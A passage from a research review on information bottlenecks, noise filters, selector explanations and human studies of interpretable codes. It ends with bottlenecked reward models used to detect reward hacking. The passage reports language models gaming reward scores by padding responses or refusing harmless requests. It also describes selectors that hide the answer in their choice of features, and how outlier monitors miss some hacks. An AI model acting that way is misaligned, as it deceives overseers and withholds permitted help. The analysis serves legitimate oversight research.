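Correlation can also make a useful coordinate look irrelevant. If two coordinates carry the same information, the filter can block one without hurting task performance. A designer can check for this by removing the coordinate that passes and retraining the filter. If the filter then lets the other coordinate through, that coordinate carries information the task requires.

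### What the weight and the other tasks decide

In the Gaussian case, if the target explains 5% of a coordinate's variance, that coordinate is no longer transmitted at β = 0.05, even though it would still help with the task. High noise therefore means that the benefit of the information did not outweigh its penalty at the chosen β. The clusters of related tasks on Grouped-MNIST also depended on the choice of β.

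A designer can avoid relying on one value of β by recording the value at which each filter closes. Freezing the encoder and retraining only the filters and decoders as β varies is better than retraining the whole network, which could rearrange the coordinates. The result would rank the coordinates by how much each contributes to a task, and would distinguish a coordinate whose filter closes at β = 0.05 from one that the task cannot use.

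The filters for one task also depend on the other tasks, because all of them shape the shared code. In the experiment with charged particles, decoders 3 and 4 received the product of the charges. If a fifth decoder's task had required one of the charges separately, the encoder might have stored the charges in two coordinates, and the entries for decoders 3 and 4 would have changed even though their tasks had not. Machado de Freitas and colleagues found that grouping depended heavily on the set of tasks and on the architecture. They believe the same is true of the physicists' method. If so, its codes are physically meaningful only when the set of experiments is well chosen and sufficiently varied.

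### Rare inputs

An average rate is a poor measure of information that matters only occasionally. Suppose a coordinate works as an alarm. It is 0 for 999 inputs out of 1,000 and 100 for the remaining one, and the filter adds noise with a standard deviation of 10. The signal's variance is about 10 and the noise variance is 100, so the coordinate seems largely blocked. Its rate is at most 0.07 bit by the Gaussian formula, and its true rate is about 0.01 bit.

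The decoder still detects nearly every alarm, because 100 is ten standard deviations from 0. The rate is low because the alarm is usually off. If the network gives a completely different answer when the alarm is on, a person who relies on the average rate will miss the coordinate's most important effect.

The problem is visible in the penalties for individual inputs. With a learned Gaussian prior, the penalty is about 0.003 bit for an ordinary input and 65 bits for an alarm, because the mean for an alarm is far from the prior's centre. A person should therefore check the largest penalties as well as the average, though this works only if the data include an alarm.

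### Explaining networks that are already trained

Researchers also add noise to finished networks to find out which parts of one particular input mattered. Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, insert a bottleneck into an image classifier and leave its weights unchanged. At each position in a hidden layer, the later layers receive

a·R + (1−a)·ε,

where R is the original value and ε is random noise with the same mean and variance as R has over many images. The number a lies between 0 and 1. For a Gaussian signal and a fixed a, the value carries ½ · log₂ [1 + a²/(1−a)²] bits, which does not depend on the size of R. The scale problem therefore does not arise.

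For each image, the method starts at a = 0.993, which lets through about 7.2 bits per value. Ten steps of gradient descent then lower a wherever this does little harm to the classification, with β weighting the information that remains. Adding up the penalty at each position gives a map in bits. In a photograph of monkeys, the faces received up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree received close to zero.

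Schulz and colleagues compared their maps with those from ten other methods on two standard classifiers. One test used images with a box drawn around the object and measured what share of the highest-scored pixels fell inside the box. On the classifier ResNet-50, the new method scored 0.620, the best alternative 0.468 and random scores 0.167. A second test removed parts of the image in order of their scores. The new method did better than the best alternative on one classifier and about as well on the other. Schulz and colleagues had tuned their settings for this second test but used published settings for the alternatives, so the first test is the fairer comparison.

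Even so, a high score on the box test shows only that a map highlights the object, and the network may have relied on something else. Schulz and colleagues themselves mention that a map for a picture of a locomotive might highlight the tracks. If the classifier does rely on the tracks, that map is correct, but the box test penalises it.

The paper guarantees that the network does not need a region with a score of zero to classify the image correctly, but adds that the network may still use it when no noise is added. If a picture shows two dogs, for example, either could be enough, and the method may discard one. After fitting, the classifier usually gives the target class a probability close to 1, which the paper interprets as a sign that the noise removed only evidence against that class. The original network may have weighed that evidence, even though the map gives it a low score.

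The noise supports a stronger conclusion about what was transmitted if it stays on after training. Machado de Freitas and colleagues add noise during both training and testing, so a coordinate never transmits more information than its rate allows. This limit would disappear if a designer turned off the noise after training to get steadier answers.

*Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers* (2020) uses the bottleneck to score the pieces of a text, and *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) adapts it to score the input instead of a hidden layer.

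In *U-Noise*, Koker, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2021) studied a network that outlines the pancreas in CT scans. They kept its weights fixed and trained a second network to set the noise level for each pixel. The training loss contains −λ log B, where B is the noise level on a scale from 0 to 1. This loss resembles the physicists' filter loss, but the −λ log B term has a lower limit because B cannot exceed 1. The second network also cannot enlarge the signal, because the scan fixes it.

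In the resulting maps, the pancreas was most important, followed by the edges of nearby organs and of the body. When Koker and colleagues set the least important pixels to zero, the network's outlines stayed nearly as accurate until about 10% of the image was hidden, then got steadily worse. They conclude that the network needs context from a large part of the scan. But they trained the maps with noise and tested them with zeros, and a network can respond differently to the two.

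A map that highlights the pancreas has another possible explanation. The largest of the noise networks worked well only if it started from the weights of the network that outlines the pancreas. It could then have located the organ itself and kept exactly that region free of noise, so that the noise pattern already showed the outline.

### Selectors that encode the answer

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) demonstrated an extreme case of this in *Have We Learned to Explain?* In the methods they studied, two networks train together: a selector receives the whole input and chooses a few parts to pass on, and a predictor answers from those parts. With one such method, L2X, the predictor recognised handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel.

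The position of a selected pixel can reveal which digit an image shows, even though the pixel's value reveals very little. The images have 784 pixels, so the choice of one can carry up to 9.6 bits, and identifying a digit takes only 3.32. The selector can therefore classify the digit itself and signal the result by picking one position for a 3 and another for a 7. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input determines the answer and there are at least as many input features as possible answers, the best solution selects at most one feature. A stronger penalty on the number of selected pixels does not prevent this code, because it needs only one pixel.

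Such a selector can also leave out the feature that matters most. In one artificial data set, the sign of one number determined which of two other groups of numbers affected the answer. The selector can pass on only the relevant group, because the predictor can infer the sign from which group it receives. L2X selected the deciding number in only 24% to 62% of cases across three data sets. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. An abnormal value might make heart imaging the best evidence of a patient's risk, while a normal value makes a chest X-ray more useful. An explanation could then list the right scan but omit the blood test that determined which scan was relevant.

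To detect these codes, they train a separate evaluator on inputs with random pixels missing. The pattern of missing pixels then carries no information about the digit, so the evaluator cannot learn a code from it. When given the single pixels that L2X selected, the evaluator identified the digit 11.4% of the time, about as often as guessing would. Their own method, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way as the evaluator. Using the pixels that REAL-X selected, its own predictor was right 93.8% of the time and the evaluator was right 86.7% of the time. Two radiologists also ranked explanations from four methods for 50 chest X-rays, and REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for the next best method.

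The evaluator can miss explanations that encode the predicted label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) reports explanations of film-review classifications that were based on the predicted label and not on how the classifier had reached it. With ten words per review, the evaluator's accuracy was 83.7%, too high to reveal the encoding, because words that usually accompany a label predict it even if the classifier never used them.

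An encoder that sets the noise separately for each input can send information through the noise level, but a fixed noise filter can't, because it is the same for every input. Suppose a coordinate's mean is always 0, but its noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 when the charge is 0 and 10 when the charge is 1. The signal-to-noise ratio is zero because the mean never varies, yet a decoder that reads values near 0 as "charge 0" and all others as "charge 1" is right about 99% of the time. The full bottleneck penalty counts this information, but a person who only compares the variation of the means with the noise will miss it.

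Methods that select parts of a graph face the same risk. A graph is a set of points with connections, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. *Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Learning via Stochastic Attention Mechanism* (2022) introduced GSAT, in which a network learns a probability of keeping each connection. The penalty pulls every probability towards a base rate r, and training on the task raises the probabilities of connections that help. A person then ranks the connections by probability. *Interpretable Prototype-based Graph Information Bottleneck* (2023) similarly replaces part of the information about each point with noise.

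A connection that GSAT ranks low can still reach the predictor. With r = 0.5, a connection at the base rate does so half the time. The selector also sees the whole graph, and *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection* (2026) describes GSAT as having the same architecture as L2X, so the selector could encode its answer in the selection. The digit experiment does not show that trained graph networks do this. Christiansen, Villadsen and colleagues (2023), in *How Faithful are Self-Explainable GNNs?*, tested several self-explaining graph networks and found limitations in both the networks and the measures of faithfulness.

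### Noise that makes features cleaner

Noise can help people interpret a network even if its level is a poor measure of what the network uses. In *Weight-based Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) studied bilinear networks, whose layers multiply two weighted sums of their inputs. They could compute directly from the weights which patterns of pixels raise or lower the network's score for each digit. Without noise in training, these patterns were speckled and gave large weights to the edges of the image, which digits rarely reach.

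They then trained with "latent noise", Gaussian noise added to the input of every layer. The noise had a standard deviation 0.33 times that of the input, so a Gaussian value could still carry about 1.7 bits. The large weights at the edges disappeared, and accuracy rose from 98.05% to 98.34%. Adding weight decay, a penalty on large weights, made the patterns even cleaner but returned accuracy to its original level.

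Pearce and colleagues report that Bricken and colleagues found in 2023 that noise leads autoencoders to learn sparse features, each active for only a few inputs, even without a sparsity penalty. Pearce and colleagues followed up on this result and suggest that noise favours strong and reliable features because the next layer must be able to distinguish them from random activity.

The same pressure could reward copying, since averaging copies also makes a signal more reliable. Consistent with this, Poole and colleagues report that noise spread information across codes, though it also made them sparser and less correlated. Correlation in the noise may matter too. Khalfaoui, Boyd and Vert (2019), in *Adaptive structured noise injection for shallow and deep neural networks*, used noise correlated across a layer and reported sparser and more disentangled codes. Correlated noise had the opposite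 effect in the β-VAE, but there the encoder could adapt its noise to undo a rotation.

Pearce and colleagues judged the patterns by eye, and the patterns combine many coordinates. Their noise was also equally strong everywhere, so its strength did not show what the network used. Such results support using noise during training and then having a person examine the weights or the code directly.

### Hard gates and quantised codes

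A hard gate passes a coordinate unchanged or replaces it with a constant. A closed gate passes exactly zero bits, so 100 closed gates also pass nothing, however large the signal. This is a clear advantage over noise for an overseer who needs a reliable list of blocked coordinates. But unlike noise, an open gate does not limit how much information the coordinate carries.

On/off gates are hard to train directly, so REAL-X learns the probability that each gate opens. Training draws random gate settings and makes the ones that worked well more likely. It uses a smooth version of the gates only to reduce noise in the gradient estimate. After training, a designer must fix each gate open or closed, because a gate that opens even once in a hundred inputs does not reliably block anything. The gate settings must also be the same for every input, or the selector can use them to encode the answer.

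A quantised code restricts each coordinate to a fixed set of values. A coordinate with four possible values carries at most 2 bits, whatever its scale. Several coordinates that encode the same signal can still add precision. If 100 two-valued coordinates switch at different levels of one signal, together they can distinguish 101 levels, or up to 6.7 bits. But each of these coordinates visibly varies, so nobody would list it as blocked. Quantising doesn't solve the problem of the alarm, which would still average only about 0.01 bit. Correlated facts also pass through open gates as easily as through noise.

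### Checks that would expose the failures

The most direct check is to freeze the encoder and train a new decoder for the task on all the coordinates that its filter supposedly blocks, with the noise left on. In the copying example, this decoder would answer a yes-or-no question with 84% accuracy. Testing one coordinate at a time would give 54%, which would be hard to distinguish from guessing with 100 test examples, because chance typically moves a score by about 5 points. Machado de Freitas and colleagues retrained filters and decoders on a frozen encoder, but did not train a decoder on the blocked coordinates alone.

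If the new decoder fails, it may be too weak to find the information. The sum of the coordinates' rates gives an upper limit on how much information they carry. If the new decoder succeeds, the information was available, but the original decoder may not have used it. To test whether it did, a person can replace the blocked values with those from another input and see whether the original decoder's answers change.

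A person can check whether the list depends on a coordinate's scale without retraining, by multiplying the coordinate and its noise by ten and dividing the decoder's weights on that coordinate by ten. The network then works exactly as before, so if the list changes, it depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. To test how much the list depends on the set of tasks, a designer can leave out one task, retrain, and compare the remaining filters.

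When facts are correlated, it is useful to compare two predictions of the supposedly blocked fact, one from everything the decoder receives and one from the true values of the factors it is meant to receive. In the mass and charge example, the true mass explains 81% of the variance in charge. If a network could explain 95% of that variance from the decoder's input, the decoder would be receiving information about charge beyond what the mass provides.

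Rare cases need their own test set. On ordinary data, detecting the alarm raises accuracy only from 99.9% to almost 100%, which is easy to miss. If half the test inputs contain the alarm, a decoder scores nearly 100% if it detects the alarm and 50% if it doesn't. To build such a test set, someone has to suspect which rare condition to include. Otherwise, they can plant one in the training data and see whether the list reveals it.

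Retraining can mislead when the selection varies with the input. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that explanations may score well after retraining because they encode the label in the positions of the removed features. *A Comprehensive and Reliable Feature Attribution Method* (2023) measures how accurately a network can answer from the unselected features, and explains that filling the gaps with zeros can make both the selected and unselected features look informative, because each set reveals which features were selected. A separate decoder that receives only this pattern, without the pixel values, would show how much of the answer the selector had encoded in it. For the single-pixel digits, this decoder should do almost as well as the original predictor.

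## Can people read and use the result?

An accurate list of what each task receives helps an overseer only if people can understand it. Most of the researchers discussed so far judged this by disentanglement scores, or by plotting coordinates against factors they already knew. Poulsen Nautrup and colleagues and Machado de Freitas and colleagues interpreted their own noise filters and did not test whether anyone else could. The experiments with participants used other kinds of code, so they provide only indirect evidence about noise filters.

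### Matching a picture with sliders

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave participants one slider for each coordinate of a code. The screen showed the decoder's picture for the current settings next to a target picture. Participants had to move the sliders until the two pictures matched closely enough, and could skip a question after 30 to 45 seconds. People who understood what the sliders did should finish more often and with less effort.

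Two of the data sets, the dSprites shapes and Sinelines, had known factors. Each Sinelines curve is a straight line with a wave added. For each data set, 15 online participants tried three networks with five coordinates: an ordinary autoencoder without a bottleneck penalty, a variational autoencoder, and a decoder that took the true factors as its coordinates. The disentanglement score, DCI, has a maximum of 1.

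| Data and network | DCI | Questions completed | Rated difficulty (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites, variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites, true factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines, autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines, variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines, true factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

On both data sets, the disentanglement score ranked the networks in the same order as people's performance did. This is a weak test, because there were only three networks per data set and two of them were extreme cases. The two variational autoencoders had the same score, yet participants rated one almost as hard as the ordinary autoencoder and the other about as easy as the true factors. Comments from a small pilot suggest that people care which factors are mixed, while the score measures only how much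 they are mixed. On dSprites, two of the sliders moved the shape diagonally, while on Sinelines one slider changed the line's slope and another its height.

Handwritten digits have no known factors, so there was no disentanglement score to compare. Fifteen participants tested each network, and each participant saw only one. They completed 38% of the questions with the ordinary autoencoder and 40% with the variational one, so the bottleneck penalty made almost no difference. The figure was 62% for β-TCVAE, which puts extra weight on total correlation, and 73% for a version that also learned from digit labels and had a separate control for the digit. Ross and colleagues set a strict significance threshold because they ran 435 statistical tests. Even the gap between 38% and 73% was not significant at that threshold, though the difference in error accumulated during the task was.

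The completion rates for digits probably understate how hard the worst codes were, because Ross and colleagues excluded anyone who matched no digits. With ten coordinates, they kept 88% of participants for the network trained with labels and only 42% for the ordinary autoencoder.

People could also complete the task without understanding the code. When the sliders made no sense, participants moved one at a time and watched whether the match improved. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation while doing it. In separate sessions, ten students thought aloud and wrote down names for the sliders. All ten could name at least one slider of the network trained with labels, and several independently gave the same slider a name like "rotate" or "skew". On average, only 20% of the students could name a given slider of the ordinary autoencoder.

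Of the three tests for a person, this experiment comes closest to the intervention test, since participants changed coordinates and saw the result. But success depended on the whole picture, so the experiment did not check whether each slider changed only one property. The disentanglement scores cover part of the content test. The prediction test requires people to say in advance what a slider will do, and the experiment did not require this.

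Increasing the number of coordinates from five to ten also reduced reported understanding more than performance. For the network trained with labels, the students' agreement that they understood many of the coordinates fell from 3.6 to 2.4 out of 5. Online participants completed 71% of the questions, down from 73%. Ross and colleagues suspect that people cannot understand a code of 100 coordinates unless they need to consider only a few at once, and the multi-task code for faces had 256.

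A simpler task gave misleading results. Other participants saw example pictures for one coordinate and said whether its value in a new picture was low, medium or high. In one version, on Sinelines, they were right 81% of the time with the ordinary autoencoder and 65% with the true factors. They could match pictures by eye without working out what the coordinate meant. Some true factors were also unfairly hard, because a wave looks nearly the same at the lowest and highest values of its phase.

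### Choosing how much detail to keep

In *Human-Guided Complexity-Controlled Abstractions* (2023), Peng, Tucker and colleagues asked people to choose how much detail a code should keep. Their encoder represents each picture of a garment as one of up to 1,000 learned prototypes, so the code carries at most 10 bits. They first trained the encoder to recognise ten kinds of garment. Then they gradually raised the weight of a penalty until the encoder could no longer tell the kinds apart, saving copies along the way.

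The penalty, as printed, grows with the uncertainty about which prototype a given picture will receive, whereas the rate would fall if the choice became more random. In practice, the encoder used fewer prototypes as the penalty's weight rose, and Peng and colleagues tracked the loss of detail by the reconstruction error.

Eighty online participants learned about a robot that sorts clothes and chose which of four saved copies of an encoder would best suit each of three ways of grouping the clothes. Some participants saw pictures of the prototypes, and others saw a plot of the reconstruction error. For sorting clothes into tops, shoes and other items, the right choice was the copy with an intermediate level of detail. Of the 20 people who saw this encoder's prototypes, 55% chose correctly, compared with 10% of the 20 who saw only its error plot and 25% expected from guessing. People who saw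 prototypes from a different type of encoder did no better than guessing.

The most detailed copy was best for the ten original kinds of garment and for an arbitrary grouping that put pullovers with dresses and sneakers. Most people picked that copy whichever display they saw.

"Best" here means best for training a new classifier on the code, not easiest for people to read. With one labelled example per group, the classifier reached about 70% accuracy at the intermediate level. With 50 examples per group, the most detailed copies did nearly as well as any other. A person's choice of level therefore matters mainly when labelled examples are scarce.

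Compression also tends to merge things that look alike, whether or not the task groups them. On photographs of living things, a heavily compressed encoder kept two prototypes that roughly separated plants from animals. On CIFAR-100, where the task's 20 groups split vehicles into two, compression only reduced accuracy. On the clothing images, one prototype of a heavily compressed copy covered dresses as well as T-shirts, pullovers, coats and shirts, although the three-way task counted dresses as "other". A picture of that prototype might not show that it covers dresses, so looking at prototypes cannot replace the content test. The participants predicted which copy would suit a task, but they did not edit a code or predict what an edit would do.

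In *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023) measured more directly how compression affects readers. They explained a reward function, which scores how desirable a situation is for an automated agent, by grouping situations with similar rewards. Readers tended to report a higher mental workload when explanations contained more bits, and to understand better what the function valued when explanations distorted the rewards less. Less distortion was also associated with better scores on a measure based on the agent's behaviour in a grid-navigation task, but not in a task with coloured samples and more complicated pictures.

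Fewer bits can therefore make an explanation both less tiring and less informative. None of the three tests applies directly to the groups, because the groups summarised a reward function that was already known.

### Sending sentences instead of numbers

A designer can avoid having to name coordinates by passing along text that people can already read. In *An Information Bottleneck Approach for Controlling Conciseness in Rationale Extraction*, Paranjape, Joshi and colleagues (2020) object that the usual bottleneck code is "not human-interpretable" because it is a compressed list of numbers. In their design, one network selects sentences from a text and another answers from those sentences alone. The designer chooses a target share π of sentences to keep, and the penalty grows as the probability of keeping each sentence moves away from π.

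They compared the selected sentences with passages that people had marked as evidence for the right answer. The agreement score in the table runs from 0 to 100 and is lenient, because two passages count as matching if their overlap is at least a tenth of the text they cover together. The third column shows the score when the network also learned from people's marks on a quarter of the training examples. The last column shows the score when the whole text is selected.

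| Task | Selected by the network | With a quarter of the marks | Whole text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checking facts (FEVER) | 45.5 | 66.6 | 36.2 |
| Reading questions (MultiRC) | 24.3 | 54.4 | 29.2 |
| Film reviews | 39.6 | 43.4 | 47.3 |
| Yes-or-no questions (BoolQ) | 16.5 | 32.3 | 15.0 |
| Results of medical trials | 10.0 | 13.3 | 9.7 |
| Beer reviews | 52.3 | – | 37.8 |

On film reviews and MultiRC, the text the network selected matched human marks less closely than the whole text did. Using human marks improved the match on every task where they were available, most of all on MultiRC. Like concept labels, these marks provided guidance that compression alone did not.

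Paranjape and colleagues also warn that pulling the selection towards a fixed rate doesn't necessarily remove information. If a selector keeps every sentence of every text, its choices carry no information about the text, but it still passes on the whole text. They prevent this by setting the fixed rate, π, below one half.

That solution limits how many sentences pass, but not how much information each one contains. With π = 0.2, keeping a sentence with certainty adds log₂(1/0.2) = 2.32 bits to the penalty and dropping one with certainty adds 0.32 bits, whether the sentence has four words or forty. The selector also reads the whole text, so its choice of sentences could signal the answer, as the choice of a single pixel did for digits.

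Readable evidence could still help people notice mistakes. The network accepted the claim that "unforced labor" is a reason for human trafficking, probably because the text mentioned forced labour. Someone who saw the claim beside the evidence might notice the confusion. But agreement with earlier marks cannot show whether readers would notice it, or whether they could predict how the answer would change if a sentence were missing. The comparison with marks is relevant to only one of the three tests, the content test, and it checks where the evidence is but doesn't measure what else the sentences reveal.

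### Correcting a model's concepts

Two teams recently tested concept bottleneck models with participants. Their results concern the value of named concepts, but because the models had no information penalty, they don't show whether compression makes the names more reliable.

In the larger project, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (2026), Bogani, Debole and colleagues asked 363 people to sort emails as legitimate or fraudulent, and 342 others to tell two sparrow species apart. Each person judged ten items. Some had no help, some saw only the model's answer, and some also saw six concepts, such as "time pressure" or "striped chest". A fourth group could change the concepts and see the answer update. The model was right on eight of the ten items. The table gives people's accuracy in per cent.

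| Help from the model | Emails | Sparrows | Sparrows, model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 | 74 |
| Answer only | 81 | 79 | 85 |
| Answer and fixed concepts | 83 | 82 | 90 |
| Answer and editable concepts | 83 | 83 | 89 |

People who saw the concepts did only slightly better than the 80% they would have scored by copying the model. Concepts did not significantly raise overall accuracy in either task compared with seeing only the answer.

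Concepts did help people reject some of the model's wrong answers. When the model misjudged an email, people who saw fixed concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the model's answer. The difference just reached statistical significance, but it is the most direct evidence in these experiments that a readable code helps people catch errors.

Few people corrected the concepts themselves. With emails, people changed 22% of the wrongly detected concepts and 9% of the correct ones. Unless more than 29% of the concepts were wrong, most of these edits altered a correct value, though some people may have been exploring rather than correcting errors. Accuracy was about the same with edits (82%) as without (83%). The sparrow concepts were easier to see, and people changed 33% of the wrong ones and 5% of the correct ones. Accuracy was 88% on the items they edited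 and 79% on the rest.

About a third of the participants who could edit concepts never did. Excluding them raises accuracy on sparrows with editable concepts to 86%, significantly above the 79% for the answer alone. The participants who edited may have been more attentive. Bogani and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole gain, because excluding participants who never edited made no difference for emails. But attention may matter more with unfamiliar birds, so the email result does not settle the question.

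The sparrow pictures came from CUB, the bird data set used for many of the concept results described earlier. Bogani and colleagues point out that CUB assigns concepts by species, so a bird photographed from behind can still carry the label "striped breast". They chose pictures in which every concept was visible and checked the labels by hand. Without such checks, a person who corrects a concept to match the picture may contradict the official label.

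In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, Cunnington and colleagues, 2025), 12 people trained in dermatology each diagnosed ten pictures of skin conditions. Seven of them made 93 edits in total to the model's concepts, and only 14 changed its diagnosis. The edits often made the concepts more accurate, but the model's diagnoses mostly did not improve. Furby and colleagues infer that the model weighted the concepts differently from people. Simulated corrections like those of Galliamov and colleagues can therefore overstate how much real users will gain.

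The experts agreed with the model's first diagnosis 65.6% of the time when they edited concepts and 81.8% of the time when they did not. The model was right on 70% of the pictures, so Furby and colleagues suggest that editing helped experts trust it to the right degree. But the experts may instead have edited when they already disagreed with the model. Their own accuracy was almost the same for those who edited (78.6%) and those who did not (78.0%).

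In a second experiment, 104 non-experts played blackjack with advice from a model. Those who edited concepts agreed with the model 86.7% of the time, compared with 77.1%, but were not significantly more accurate. Furby and colleagues see a risk of over-trust. Each group had only 13 people, and Bogani and colleagues add that the sliders may have confused players, since the concepts were yes-or-no facts.

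Both teams compared concepts with their labels, which is part of the content test, and let people change a concept and see the new answer. Neither measured leakage or asked people to predict the new answer before seeing it. The experts' edits had only a small effect, which suggests that people would often have predicted wrongly.

### Approval and caught errors

People's ratings did not match how much the concepts helped them. The blackjack players rated how well the model explained itself, out of 1. Those who had an accurate model but no explanations gave it 0.74, as high as several groups that had concepts they could edit. The skin experts' average was 0.68, which is typical for this scale.

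Bogani and colleagues found that neither fixed nor editable concepts raised overall trust in the model. People who edited concepts were less inclined than those who saw only the answer to agree that the system could outperform a novice. They may have noticed its mistakes, in which case lower trust was appropriate. Editable concepts also raised people's confidence in their own sparrow judgements compared with having no help, but this does not show that they caught more errors.

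Participants could catch wrong answers and wrongly detected concepts. An overseer would also need to notice when a correctly labelled coordinate carries other information. In the email and sparrow tasks, the screen showed each concept only as detected or not detected, which would have hidden any information leaked through finer differences between values.

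## What happens in language and reward models

Most of the networks described so far were small and worked on pictures or simple physical data. The systems that people most want to oversee are language models, which developers train partly with reward models. A reward model scores a response by predicting how much people would like it, and developers train the language model to write responses that score highly.

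The language model may learn to raise the score without writing better responses, for example by padding them or refusing harmless requests. Researchers call this reward hacking. A bottleneck in the reward model might reduce it by removing features that people do not care about, and would also give an overseer a short code to inspect.

### A bottleneck before the score

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put the bottleneck near the end of the reward model. A language model reads the prompt and the response, and an extra layer turns its final hidden state into a mean and a noise spread for each coordinate. A small decoder computes the score from the noisy code. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one people preferred. For each pair, training minimises

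−log p + β · (K₁ + K₂),

where p is the probability that the model gives to the choice people made, based on the difference between the two scores. K₁ and K₂ are the bottleneck penalties for the two codes, with a fixed unit prior. A larger β means more compression, and the best settings in one test were β = 0.1 and 128 coordinates.

Miao and colleagues describe the aim as limiting I(X;T|Y), the information in the code T beyond the preference label Y. The bound they train with penalises the whole rate instead, including information that predicts the preference. Neither version requires readable coordinates. The decoder could work perfectly well with a code that stored the score in one coordinate and nothing in the other 127, but a person reading that code would learn no more than the score.

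In a simulation, a larger reward model stood in for human judges, and the researchers reversed a quarter of its labels. With an ordinary reward model, the score that training maximised kept rising while the simulated judges' score eventually fell, whereas both kept rising with the bottleneck. In tests with real preference data and a 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4 compared the trained language models' answers to requests for help. It preferred answers from the model trained with the bottleneck 54.5% of the time and answers from the model trained with an ordinary reward model 12.0% of the time, with ties in the rest.

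A fairer baseline is an ordinary reward model with the usual KL penalty, which discourages the language model from changing its word probabilities too much. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compared the bottleneck version with this baseline on four models. The table gives the percentage of responses that the bottleneck version won and lost when GPT-4 judged them against the baseline's. In the last column, training also penalised responses with unusual codes.

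| Language model | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Harmlessness, unusual codes penalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 64.4 – 9.9 | 34.9 – 28.4 | 42.8 – 16.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 70.5 – 9.1 | 37.6 – 32.9 | 45.2 – 20.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1 – 14.7 | 29.7 – 37.8 | 33.9 – 27.1 |
| Llama3-8B | 63.1 – 12.1 | 25.1 – 27.3 | 42.1 – 18.8 |

On harmlessness, the bottleneck alone did worse than the usual restraint on two of the four models. The gains are therefore less consistent than the paper's summary suggests, at least without the second penalty. All these models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the 2024 paper lists much larger ones as unexplored.

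### Flagging unusual codes

The second penalty relies on a pattern Miao and colleagues noticed in the codes. Responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked lay far from those the language model wrote before reward training. The 2024 version grouped the new responses into clusters and measured the distance from each cluster's centre to the nearest old response. When an ordinary reward model guided training, this measure jumped between steps 600 and 700. Miao and colleagues propose stopping training when the measure changes by more than ten times its average earlier change.

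The 2025 version tests each response separately. If μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of the old codes, the squared distance of a new code t is

D² = (t−μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (t−μ).

This measure, the Mahalanobis distance, gives more weight to shifts in directions where the old codes varied little. For Gaussian codes, the squared distance D² has a known distribution, and the method flags any response with a D² so large that it would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. With 128 coordinates, D² averages 128 for ordinary responses, and the threshold is about 168. The method uses the share of flagged responses to measure how serious the hacking is.

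Across the four models and fifteen data sets, hacked responses stood out in this way, while other new responses stayed close to the old ones. In an ordinary reward model's hidden layer, outliers did not reliably indicate hacking. This is evidence that compression can make a code useful for monitoring. However, GPT-4 labeled responses as hacked using a list of known faults, such as excessive caution, missing the point and repetition, so it could have missed other kinds of hacking.

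The distance also works equally well if the coordinates mean nothing to a person. Any invertible linear transformation of the coordinates changes t, μ and Σ together and leaves D² the same, so (m, q) and (m+q, m−q) produce identical flags. A flag marks a response as unusual, but somebody still has to read the response to find out what is wrong.

Separate factors would help with narrower faults. Suppose a hack shifts one of 128 coordinates by five standard deviations and leaves the others unchanged. Its squared distance averages 153, so the test misses it about four times in five. Testing each coordinate separately would usually catch it. That test does depend on the axes, though, because a mixed code would spread the shift over many coordinates.

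A check for unusual codes can flag good responses. The score depends only on the code, so a response that scores far above all earlier ones must have an unusual code, even if the score is right. The check will also miss bad responses with ordinary codes and ordinary scores.

### What compression removed

Liu and Shukla studied how a bottleneck changes what a reward model represents in *Compression at a Cost* (ICML 2026). They used reward models trained on safety preferences and trained sparse autoencoders on the layers just before and just after the bottleneck. A sparse autoencoder describes a network's internal values as a weighted sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. Researchers then try to name each feature from the texts that activate it. Liu and Shukla tracked which features remained after the bottleneck at different values of β.

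The spurious features disappeared completely, but the safety-related features also became weaker. On RewardBench, a general test of reward models, ordinary models had a higher average score than the bottleneck model with the best β. Liu and Shukla conclude that compression produces models specialised for safety auditing at the expense of general judgement.

Miao and colleagues had found the opposite on the same benchmark in 2025, where the bottleneck raised accuracy on all four models by 1.2 to 3.8 points. The training data may explain the difference, since Miao and colleagues used preferences about both helpfulness and harmlessness, while Liu and Shukla used preferences about safety. Information about what makes a good mathematics answer rarely matters for a safety judgement, so a penalty would remove it from a model trained on safety alone. A reward model trained without the penalty is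 under less pressure to discard what it inherited from the language model.

The complete drop should also be checked by training a new decoder to predict the spurious property from the compressed code. Even when a sparse autoencoder finds no feature for a property, information about it may remain, spread faintly over many coordinates, and the decoder would show whether it does. Miao and colleagues report that language models trained with their bottleneck write shorter responses, and take this as a sign that the code ignores length. This is only indirect evidence, because they measured the length of the responses and not what the code contained.

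### Sparse features as short descriptions

Sparse autoencoders can be seen as a form of compression, since a list of the few active features and their strengths is a short description of a network's state. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) builds on this idea with autoencoders based on minimum description length, the principle of preferring the explanation that takes the fewest bits to write down. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) considers polysemanticity, the mixing of several meanings in one feature, alongside rate and distortion.

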